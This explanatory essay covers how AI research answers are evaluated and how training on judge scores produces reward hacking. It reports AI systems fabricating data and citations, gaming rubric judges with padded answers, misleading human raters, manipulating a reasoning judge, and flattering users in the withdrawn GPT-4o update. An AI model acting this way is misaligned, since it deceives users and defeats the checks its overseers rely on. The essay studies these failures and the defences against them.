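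The files that the systems have to use contain deliberate traps. In one task, a presentation gives 5.5 minutes as the length of a customer call at the best call centres, but a footnote in another file corrects this to 6.2 minutes. The client's calls take 6.8 minutes, so a system that misses the footnote will calculate a gap of 1.3 minutes instead of 0.6. It may then write a detailed and well-argued plan based on a gap more than twice the real one.

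Some systems also invented data. A language model that sorted the consultants' comments found fabricated data in 48 of Claude Opus 4.6's 70 answers, compared with 17 for OpenAI's system and 16 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These counts are rough because a simpler keyword search often labelled the comments differently.

The consultants' scores show that they could judge the analysis separately from the data. They gave Claude a zero for data integrity on 22 tasks but a zero for analytical rigour on only 8, so at least 14 answers got some credit for their reasoning even though their data got none. On one logistics task, Claude's citations led to real pages, but the pages were about an electronic component and reading data files in Python. A judge that preferred more citations and didn't open them would have counted these in the answer's favour.

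Depth and accuracy can therefore rise together when one system does better research than another. A trade-off is more likely when the same system adds claims it is less sure of. Suppose a report makes 20 claims and 19 are right. The system then adds 20 speculative claims, of which 15 are right. The report now has 34 right claims instead of 19, but it has six errors instead of one, and its accuracy has fallen from 95% to 85%. A judge that doesn't check the new claims will see only the added detail.

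## What does a high score for originality measure?

DeepResearchEval counts originality as part of insight, together with depth, logic and value. A rater can look for depth in the answer itself, but whether an idea is new depends on what other people have already written, and no rater has read all of it. A score for originality therefore mostly measures whether an idea is new to the rater.

In the bridge example, Answer A got an eight for originality after comparing the collapse to a bone fracture. If the comparison comes from a textbook on metal fatigue, a rater who hasn't read the book will credit the chatbot with a borrowed idea. If the answer also claims that cracks in a steel girder heal when traffic stops for a few weeks, that will look original too, because it is false and the rater won't have read it in any sound source. Correct claims about a well-studied subject are usually already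 in print, so being wrong can make an answer look more original.

Explanations that look original only because the rater doesn't recognise a published idea or misses a false claim can outnumber those that are both new and correct. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 explanations, and 60 of them already appear in published work. Of the other 40, 10 are correct and 30 rest on a false claim. The rater recognises 45 of the published explanations and misses all the false claims, so the remaining 15 published explanations and all 40 new ones look original. Only 10 of those 55, or 18%, are both new and correct.

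### Research ideas before and after the experiment

The best-known evidence comes from research proposals. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited more than 100 natural language processing researchers, who wrote their own ideas and reviewed ideas without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written them. The AI system looked up published papers, produced 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ran a tournament to find the best. Reviewers rated the AI ideas as slightly less feasible than the experts' ideas but more novel, and the difference in novelty was unlikely to be due to chance.

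The reviewers saw only written proposals, and even experts find novelty hard to judge, as the researchers acknowledged. The researchers therefore ran a follow-up in which people carried out the ideas. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned ideas to 43 expert researchers, who each spent over 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a four-page paper. Other experts then reviewed the papers, again without knowing where the ideas came from. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists how the average scores, on a ten-point scale, changed between the proposal and the finished paper.

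| Score | Change for AI ideas | Change for human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

At the proposal stage, reviewers expected the AI ideas to be more effective, scoring them 6.00 against 4.83 for the human ideas. After the experiments, the AI ideas scored 4.13 and the human ideas 4.78, though the second difference could be due to chance.

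Reviewers of a proposal have to guess how an experiment will turn out, and they overestimated the AI ideas. Si and colleagues ruled out the explanation that the people doing the experiments had spoiled the ideas by changing them. The way the AI system chose its ideas may have contributed. It used a tournament to pick a few winners from thousands, and if the tournament favoured ideas that sounded promising, it would have selected for the same quality that misled the reviewers.

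Novelty scores fell less than the others, but any drop is odd because a failed experiment doesn't make an idea less new. The finished papers may have made it easier to see how close an idea was to earlier work. Disappointing results may also have lowered the novelty scores through a halo effect. Either way, the original novelty ratings depended on more than whether the ideas were new.

### Looking for the source

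In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for existing work that resembled 50 AI-written research documents, instead of asking how novel the documents were. The experts judged that 24% of the documents either paraphrased an earlier paper, with a method that matched it step by step, or borrowed significantly from one. None of these documents acknowledged the source.

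With only 50 documents, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 14% to 37%. The true figure could be higher than the experts' count, because an expert can miss a source, or lower, because experts told to look for similarities may be too quick to see them. But the result shows how much it matters what reviewers are asked, since they have to search to name the closest earlier paper but not to give a novelty score.

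The plagiarism detectors built into the systems that wrote the documents did not flag them. In separate experiments, Gupta and Pruthi had a language model plagiarise ideas on purpose, and automated detectors did a poor job of catching them.

### Can AI judges predict which ideas experts prefer?

If experts struggle to judge ideas, AI judges might too. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this with proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Each researcher had about six minutes per proposal, then discussed disagreements with a partner and revised their scores.

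At first, when one researcher preferred a proposal, another who had scored the same pair agreed 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68%, counting only judgments in which the researcher felt strongly confident. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They estimate that another researcher would choose the same proposal 77% of the time.

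The best AI judge, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time. Nearly all the other models were close enough to 50% that they could have been guessing. Part of the problem was that the models gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered its particular question, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions.

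Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents but scored near chance on TASTE. A test with 92 pairs has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so it can't rank the models reliably.

The 60% figure measures how well a model predicts overall preferences, which depend only partly on originality. Baig and colleagues therefore asked five models which proposal in each pair was more novel compared with existing safety research, and asked about importance separately.

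| The model's view of which proposal was… | Correlation with researchers' preferences | Correlation with the model's own preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Newer | 0.36 to 0.51 | −0.22 to 0.12 |
| More important | 0.07 to 0.23 | 0.56 to 0.83 |

The researchers tended to prefer the proposals that the models rated as newer. But the models' own choices hardly depended on newness. They followed the models' ratings of importance, which poorly predicted what the researchers preferred. This fits an earlier finding, reported in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026), that language models reviewing papers focus on technical validity and give novelty less attention than experts do. Nobody checked whether the proposals were new, so the models and the researchers may only have shared an impression of newness.

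Recordings of the discussions show that the researchers' knowledge of earlier work varied. The main cause of 9% of 129 disagreements was that one researcher didn't know about a relevant study. In another 21%, the researchers gave different weight to importance, novelty and how easy the project would be. In one case, a researcher defended a proposal as a sensible first step and said she had not seen papers on the subject. Her partner marked it down for lacking novelty, and after discussing it they kept almost the same rankings.

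Baig and colleagues also describe an informal trial from December 2025, in which they picked two AI-written proposals from 40 and entered them in a real selection round without telling the people who ran it. One came 37th out of 74 and the other came last, and nobody noticed that a model had written them. Baig and colleagues take this partly as a sign that models can write good proposals and partly that hurried reviewers can't judge them well.

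### When someone can check the result

Even so, models can clearly have original ideas in mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, long one of the most famous open problems, has had a computer-checkable proof since November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) mentions in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the proof came via Claude and uses the proof language Lean. In its announcement of *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI also credits its model with helping to solve long-standing open problems.

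Using a famous open problem guards against both errors in the bridge example. Specialists have spent decades looking for a solution, so they would very likely know of a published one, and the proof checker catches false steps. This means nobody has to rely on an impression of originality. The first safeguard is weaker for a less famous problem, because "open" may only mean that whoever compiled the list doesn't know of a solution.

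Models also do well on unpublished problems with checkable answers. *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes a test of 50 research-level problems in theoretical physics, most of which would take a leading expert up to a day. GPT-6 Astra got 98% of them right, at an average cost of under three dollars each. It could not have copied the answers from a paper, but the physicists had already chosen the questions.

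The contrast also appears in AI safety research. Baig and colleagues found that models were poor at predicting which safety proposals researchers would prefer. But in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave automated researchers ten problems that public benchmarks can measure, such as deception and sycophancy. The automated researchers proposed training methods, and the strongest significantly reduced the problems.

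Choosing a question worth asking seems to be harder for AI than designing a study. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, mention the claim, made in some analyses, that AI now exceeds a human expert baseline in "experimental research taste", or judgment about experiments. In their own test, they compared new models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. A better study design has recognisable features, such as a suitable comparison group, whereas the value of a question may become clear only years later.

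Researchers can avoid the wait by testing models on past literature. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave six models the research literature as it stood in 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of each field but fell far behind on concrete approaches. This tests whether a model can anticipate a field, which is different from originality, because a brilliant idea that nobody else had in 2026 would score worse than a predictable one.

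### Stories and advertising ideas

A false statement does no harm in a short story, so accuracy matters much less in creative work. Borrowing is still a problem, because a plot taken from an obscure story will look new to most readers.

How closely AI judges match people depends on the task. For *LitBench* (2025), Fein, Russo and colleagues collected 2,480 pairs of Reddit stories and recorded which story in each pair readers had preferred. The best general-purpose judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose the same story 73% of the time, and models trained on readers' preferences reached 78%. In *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), 678 people in creative jobs compared marketing ideas by different models. AI judges' rankings of the models matched theirs only weakly and inconsistently. People preferred the best model to the worst only about 61% of the time, so there was little for a judge to match.

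Both projects used models that are now old, and both recorded which work people liked. A popular story can be conventional, so even a judge that predicted readers' votes perfectly might not recognise originality.

### Four checks, from cheap to expensive

An evaluator should first decide whether the answer needs to be new. For someone who asks whether to sign a lease, correct, familiar advice is more useful. Even when Baig and colleagues had a model write research proposals, they told it that "novelty has no intrinsic value" and that it should aim for impact.

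When newness matters, the easiest check is to search for earlier work. Gupta and Pruthi found that plagiarism software isn't enough, so the evaluator should search for the problem and the method in the terms that specialists use. An AI system can run the search if a person opens the papers it finds. Proposals often make this easier by including claims that a search can test directly. For example, the AI-written proposal that came last in the December 2025 trial called the range of possible methods "quite vast and unexplored".

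The next step is to ask a specialist in that exact subject, "What is the closest thing to this that you know of?" This is a better question than "How original is this from 1 to 10?" because the evaluator can look up the answer and compare it with the idea. Two specialists who compare notes will also catch some papers that one of them missed.

A search or a precedent supplied by a specialist can show that an idea is borrowed, but the evaluator still has to check the claims the idea rests on. In the bridge example, the comparison with bone is of little use if cracked steel doesn't heal. An evaluator who can't check everything should start with the claim that would invalidate the idea if it were false.

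Carrying out the idea is usually the most expensive check. The 43 projects in the follow-up by Si and colleagues took more than 4,300 hours of expert work. The cost is falling quickly for ideas that an AI system can test on a computer, and for some of them an experiment may now cost less than an hour of a specialist's time. But a successful experiment shows only that an idea works, and a copied idea can work too, so the evaluator still needs to look for a precedent.

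The table shows the results of the four checks on the 55 explanations that looked original to the rater in the earlier example. These numbers are also invented.

| After this step | Borrowed | False | New and correct | Share new and correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater's impression | 15 | 30 | 10 | 18% |
| Search for earlier work | 5 | 30 | 10 | 22% |
| Specialist names a precedent | 1 | 30 | 10 | 24% |
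| Verify the main claims | 1 | 6 | 10 | 59% |
| Carry out the idea | 1 | 0 | 10 | 91% |

Searching for precedents removes nearly all the borrowed explanations here, but it barely raises the share that is new and correct, because most of the explanations that looked original were false. The search would make a bigger difference with a chatbot that copies more and invents less.

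## What happens when a model is trained on such scores?

An inflated score can lead an evaluator to pick the wrong chatbot, but training a model on that score can do more damage, because the model learns to produce more of whatever raises it. Researchers call this reward hacking when the score rises while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls. The term doesn't imply that the model meant to cheat.

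### Training on ratings

The developer has the model write answers to a request and rates them. The developer then adjusts the model to make the higher-rated answers more likely and the others less likely, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains. Training repeats this for thousands of requests. People can't rate that many answers, so the rating, or reward, usually comes from a substitute. This can be a reward model, which learns from pairwise comparisons to predict what people prefer, or an AI judge with a rubric, which developers use for questions that have no answer key.

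### How a small error grows

Suppose a model gives a confident wrong answer to a question 10% of the time and a correct one the rest of the time, and the judge scores the wrong answer 0.1 points higher. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a standard, idealised formula for what training does next (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or training on people's preferences):

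new probability ∝ old probability × e^(*βr*)

Here *r* is the reward, *β* is how strongly training pushes towards high rewards, and ∝ means "proportional to", because the probabilities must be rescaled to add up to 1.

| Training pressure (*β*) | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 10 | 23% |
| 20 | 45% |
| 40 | 86% |

The judge's error is 0.1 points in every row. Only the training pressure changes.

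According to Shapira and colleagues, a trait spreads when it is over-represented among the answers with the highest rewards. If the model never gives the wrong answer, training has nothing to amplify. But a developer can't rule out the problem by checking average rewards, because wrong answers that score lower on average may still become dominant when training optimizes strongly for reward, if a few of them score extremely high. In experiments on sycophancy, the reward gap predicted which way the model's behaviour would drift. The likely source of the error in that case is a modest preference for agreement in the preference data.

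Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the general pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one reward model as a "gold standard" in place of human raters, trained a second on its labels, and optimised against the second. The score from the second model kept rising, but the gold-standard score rose and then fell. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that a similar rise and fall also appears in training methods that don't use a reward model. Training therefore tends to improve answers at first and make them worse later.

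### A weak judge and a strong judge

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the same pattern with rubrics. Their reward for an answer is:

*R* = [Σ *w*⁺*g* + Σ |*w*⁻|(1 − *g*)] / Σ |*w*|

The weights *w*⁺ are for things an answer should contain, and the negative weights *w*⁻ are for faults. The judge sets *g* to 1 if it finds the item in the answer and to 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a rubric gives 5 for naming a drug's main side effect, 3 for advising a check-up and −2 for making a false medical claim. An answer that does all three gets (5 + 3 + 0)/10 = 0.8. An answer that names the side effect, makes no false claim and forgets the check-up gets (5 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.7. (The rubrics in the experiment had only positive weights, with items such as "contains no medically incorrect statements", which gives the same result.)

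Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 12,500 medical questions and separately on about 19,800 science questions. They ran each training once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger and more expensive one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers with the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in training.

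Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria for which the model had just started to get credit and calculated what share, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

| Questions | Weak judge, start of training | Weak judge, end of training | Strong judge, throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 39% | 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% | 75% | 19–28% |

A growing share of the model's apparent progress was undeserved with the weak judge, while the share with the strong judge was much lower and showed no upward trend. Larger versions of the trained model, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak judge in the same way.

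These percentages cover only new credits, so they don't mean that 65% of the medical model's total score was false. By the panel's grading, that model improved from 0.25 before training to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450 while the weak judge's score kept rising.

The judges' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. In some cases, the criterion asked for two things and the judge gave credit for one. In others, the judge credited a claim or explanation that the answer never stated. In the rest, it accepted something on the right topic in place of the exact point. The strong judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, in roughly the same proportions.

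The panel can be wrong too. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with human experts, the panel members scored between 79 and 81 out of 100 for agreement, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76 on medicine and 75 on science. That is a small lead for a panel used as the reference. However, the test used answers from older GPT-4 models, which had not been trained against GPT-4o-mini and so had not learned to exploit its weaknesses.

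### When the judge follows the rubric and the answers still get worse

A better judge didn't solve the whole problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge to the original model's answers. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
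|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

A likely explanation is that the rubrics mostly reward answers for including things. An answer meets a presence-based criterion by including something, such as a fact, a caveat or a table. It meets an absence-based criterion if its claims are true or if something unwanted is missing. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort 12,956 criteria from 500 medical rubrics, and presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight. Absence-based criteria carried 8.6%, and those that required the judge to verify correctness carried 3.6%.

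During training, the share of presence-based criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Criteria for safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, gained the most, rising from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778.

The imbalance is hard to avoid when writing a rubric, because an expert can list the facts that a good answer should contain but can't list every false statement that a bad one might make. Presence-based criteria still reward some accuracy. About half of the total weight was for specific statements, such as how blood volume changes in pregnancy, and an answer usually has to get the fact right to meet one of these.

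The 0.85-point fall in factual correctness doesn't establish that the model became less accurate, because the panel's instructions tied the score to the number of false claims. One or two errors meant a 5, and three or four meant a 3. An answer with 10 claims and one error would get a 5, and an answer with 30 claims and three errors would get a 3, though both are 90% accurate. The instructions also required a long list with several errors to score lower than a short answer with none. As the model met more presence-based criteria, its answers contained more wrong claims, but the share of claims that were wrong was almost unrelated to its scores on those criteria (a correlation of −0.008). Readers of the longer answers would still meet more errors.

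Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence on the cause is correlational, since they never trained a model on a rubric with different weights. They also say that the reference judges are models, which may share blind spots with the judges used in training. And they ran each training set-up only once, so they can't tell how much the results would vary by chance.

### Does the adding-up cause the problem?

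*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) comes closer to testing cause and effect. Its researchers trained another small model, Qwen3-4B, on medical rubrics. Its score for coverage, the kind of score that training rewarded, rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score for appropriateness, based on doctors' criteria that training didn't use, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that answer, one of which was not to bury the advice about when to seek care.

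The researchers then kept every criterion word for word and changed only how the reward combined them. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria worth one point each, and one of them requires sending the patient to the emergency department. With a simple sum, an answer that leaves this out can still get nine points. If that criterion is in a group of four that earns points only when all four are met, the same answer gets six.

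Grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Cutting answer length by 42% recovered almost none, so length alone wasn't the problem. A fuller version of the method, which also lists faults that cancel a group's points, raised the model's appropriateness to 36.8 and coverage to 35.0, but its answers were still far less appropriate than before training.

A developer can detect this incentive before training by editing the untrained model's answers and checking how the reward changes. When the researchers did this, mentioning one more relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as harmless rewording changed it.

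The damage varied by field. Two AI judges from different companies, comparing answers without a rubric, both preferred the untrained model in medicine but the trained model in writing and dialogue. In science, one judge preferred the untrained model in 1% of comparisons and the other in 90%. AI judges also scored appropriateness, using criteria written by doctors, but the doctors didn't grade the answers.

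### Can training make errors harder for people to spot?

The judges in these experiments were all models, but Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write short programs, then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge whether the answers were right. The readers had three minutes for each answer, the students had ten minutes for each program, and both groups earned more for correct judgements.

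After training, people approved more of the answers, but the share that were correct barely rose. In one of the two versions of the story task, people accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% afterwards. For programs, the figure rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The trained story model invented more convincing quotations and statistics. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that passed the few simple tests people tried.

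The study's set-up was very unusual, though researchers often cite it as proof that ordinary training teaches models to mislead. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code for *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, an article on the ICLR Blogposts site. They found that the training program had cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions became impossible to answer. The reward model never saw the stories. With the trained model unable to learn the right answers and the reward model unable to check them, training could only make the answers sound more convincing.

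When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll restored the full stories and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They repaired only one of the original study's three set-ups and didn't repeat the tests with people. The result is also hard to attribute to the missing text alone, because accuracy no longer fell when they used the newer model with the shortened stories, though it stayed near chance. They accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading answers, but argue that the original study reveals little about how often this happens in normal training.

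### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best evidence from a real product is OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update it withdrew. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations, including those of behaviour, looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the tests it used to approve a release measured it. The company gave the good results more weight than the testers' concerns and released the new version.

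The update reached all users on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release even when user tests look good, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and to let some users try certain updates early.

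OpenAI's account doesn't prove that the thumbs-up reward caused the problem. The company called it an early assessment, published no figures, and had changed several things at once. But the user test could not independently check that reward, because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users reward flattery, flattering answers will score well in both the training and the test.

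### Noticing the problem during training

A developer can guard against this by checking the model with a second judge that isn't used in training. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and, every 20 steps, also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade answers to a separate set of questions. Claude costs about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, which is affordable for an occasional check but not for every answer in training.

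On medical questions, both judges' scores rose at first. The score Claude gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. A constant difference in strictness between the judges can't explain this pattern, because the two curves would then have the same shape. The pattern could still arise if the second judge's errors grew as the answers changed, so the researchers also checked which criteria GPT-4o-mini was wrongly crediting.

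Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal that needs no second judge, the self-internalization gap. The model writes answers while it can see the rubric. The developer then calculates how likely the same model would be to write those answers with and without the rubric in view:

*Δ* = average of [log *p*(answer | question) − log *p*(answer | question and rubric)]

The calculation averages the logarithms over the words, or parts of words, in each answer. If the average is −1.3 without the rubric and −0.8 with it, the gap is −0.5. As the model learns to write such answers without the rubric, the gap moves towards zero. In the four main training runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and its best point came within 100 steps of the panel's. With a weak judge, the gap stopped closing partway through training, a warning sign that was absent from the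 judge's own score.

However, the gap can't reveal a bad rubric, because it measures how close the model is to answers written for that rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept improving to the end, but the panel still preferred the original model when judging without the rubric.

It is hard to test a warning sign when nobody knows exactly when the hacking began. In June 2026, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test bed that solves this by adding a known bias to an AI judge:

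biased score = ordinary score + 0.5*b*

Here *b* is 1 if the answer contains a chosen feature, such as praise for itself, and 0 if it doesn't. Training uses the biased score, but the researchers can track the ordinary score separately.

The model learned to exploit the judge's bias in six of eight runs. In the instruction-following runs, this began at about step 116 when the judge favoured certain words, step 301 when it favoured a particular format and step 478 when it favoured self-praise. The model exploited a bias sooner when good answers already tended to have the favoured feature. If this pattern holds, a model would quickly discover a judge's bias towards detail, because good answers are often detailed, but six runs are weak evidence for a general rule.

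On a test of health conversations, ordinary training raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bias lowered it to 36.1. Scores on a general chat benchmark sometimes hardly changed, possibly because its AI judge also rewarded the same tricks. Wang, Hao and colleagues also built an AI agent that searches training records for the point where hacking starts, and they can check its answer using the test bed.

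### Making the score harder to exploit

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) compares exploiting a rubric to overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training material too well. If the criteria stay the same at every training step, a shortcut that works once will keep working. For example, opening every answer with a bulleted summary may always satisfy "well organised".

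Rubric Dropout removes a random 30% to 50% of the criteria from the reward at each step. All answers to a question lose the same criteria, so their scores stay comparable. If two criteria measure nearly the same thing, dropping each with a 50% chance removes both only 25% of the time, so a refined version drops similar criteria together.

Late in training, the second judge gave the largest model an average score of 50.4 on science questions with ordinary training and 57.4 with half the criteria dropped. On medical questions, the averages were 28.2 and 30.1. Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 under ordinary training. A developer who stopped ordinary training at its peak of 67.5 would have had a better model than one who used dropout to the end and finished near 53, but would have needed a reliable warning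 sign to know when to stop.

In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) traced the problem to groups of criteria in the rubric. The score for conciseness fell while the total score rose. The score for factual reliability also fell, after adjusting statistically for its overlap with the other groups. Groups with many criteria dominated the total, so the model improved on those and got worse on the others. Their remedy is to compare answers on each group separately and then weight the groups equally.

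| Test | Before training | Ordinary rubric training | Better of two Rubric Dropout settings | Equal weight for each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 61.8 | 67.4 | 69.5 | 72.5 |
| ResearchQA (science) | 60.7 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 83.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 36.4 | 40.7 | 45.0 | 49.7 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 34.6 | 53.8 | 55.5 | 55.7 |

The scores after training are averages from late in each run. GPQA Diamond is especially informative because it is multiple-choice with an answer key, so a model can't raise its score by impressing a judge. Even ordinary rubric training improved all four scores, which is more encouraging than the medical results. On HealthBench, where the training rubrics were already fairly balanced, equal weights did no better than dropout.

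Other researchers change the rubric itself. *RubricArmor* (2026) fixes defects in the rubric before training, and *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria during training in response to the model's mistakes. MetaRubric also makes the reward depend on whether an answer covers the right points and supports what it says.

### When the second judge falls for it too

A second judge is useful only if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compared judges that give a score straight away with judges that reason first. A larger reference model supplied the labels for training the judges and later graded the results. Models trained with the quick judges showed the familiar pattern, in which their scores from those judges rose while their scores from the reference model eventually fell.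 A larger quick judge delayed this but didn't prevent it.

Models trained with the reasoning judges also scored highly with the reference judge, which is the usual test of success. But when Liu and colleagues read one model's answers, they found that it was manipulating the judge instead of doing what users had asked. The manipulation also worked on a public benchmark with a different AI judge, where this small model won about 90% of its creative writing comparisons against a stronger company model. Rewriting the reference judge's instructions to include a warning about the manipulation did not help.

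The effect was strongest in one of the three models the researchers trained, and it took roughly 700 to 1,000 training steps to appear, so a short trial could have missed it. A person reading the answers would have noticed it, because the model used the same strategy in all 100 answers the researchers inspected.

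## How can an evaluator measure accuracy separately from the rating?

An evaluator can use claim checking instead of adding another judge. A checker, either a person or an AI system, splits the answer into single claims and tests each one against evidence, without having to rate how good the answer is. The evaluator can then compare the answer's accuracy with its rating.

### From a sentence to a set of labels

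Suppose a chatbot writes, "The Harlow Bridge opened in 1967 and was then the longest in the region, but its builders used a cheaper steel than the plans required, which any competent inspector should have noticed." Evidence could settle the three factual claims in this invented sentence, but not its judgement about what an inspector should have noticed.

| Claim | What the checker finds | Label |
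|---|---|---|
| The Harlow Bridge opened in 1967 | A newspaper report of the opening | Right |
| In 1967 it was the longest bridge in the region | An official list with a longer bridge from 1961 | Wrong |
| Its builders used a cheaper steel than the plans required | No building records or other reliable account | Unknown |
| Any competent inspector should have noticed | Nothing to look up, because this is an opinion | Dropped |

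Each claim has to make sense by itself. According to *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability* (2026), a claim should state one fact, avoid words such as "this" or "the above", and add nothing the answer didn't state. "It was the longest" breaks these rules because a checker who sees only that line can't tell what was longest, or where, or when.

An answer's measured accuracy depends on how the evaluator splits it. The bridge sentence has one right claim out of three when it is split into claims. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to check long research reports, labels whole sentences instead to avoid splitting mistakes, so one wrong part makes the entire sentence wrong. Both methods are reasonable, but their accuracy figures aren't comparable.

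An evaluator should remove the answer's opinions before searching for evidence. Otherwise, the evaluator can label a claim an opinion because it is hard to confirm, which makes the answer look more accurate than it is.

*CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, strictly limits what counts as evidence. Its AI checker may not rely on the model's memory or on previews in search results, and it may not use a report as evidence for itself. If the checker fails to open a source, that doesn't count as an error in the report.

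Claims whose accuracy is unknown need their own column in the results. *EAVer* (2026) describes a checking agent with only two labels, "supported" and "unsupported", and "unsupported" includes claims that the evidence doesn't confirm.

### How many claims to check

The answers in EAVer's training data contain about 13 claims each, so 100 such answers would contain about 1,300. At three minutes a claim, a person would need about 65 hours to check them all. Checking a random sample of the claims takes much less time, and the evaluator can calculate how far off the resulting estimate is likely to be.

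If 30 of 40 sampled claims are right, the estimated accuracy is 75%. The usual 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 40) ≈ 0.13

The true figure is probably between 62% and 88%. Halving the width of that range would take four times as many claims. The range accounts for chance in which claims were sampled, but not for mistakes in checking them.

This calculation also assumes that the claims are independent, but errors often cluster. A chatbot that confuses two people with the same name may get ten claims wrong in one answer. The standard correction multiplies the margin by √(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*), where *m* is the number of claims from each answer and *ρ* measures how similar claims from the same answer are in accuracy, from 0 (no more alike than claims from different answers) to 1 (all right or all wrong). With ten claims from each of four answers and a *ρ* of 0.2, the margin grows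 from 13 points to about 22. Taking one claim from each of 40 answers avoids this clustering.

Evaluators can also handle clusters by resampling whole documents. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, drew 82 papers at random, with repeats allowed, 10,000 times and recorded how much the result varied.

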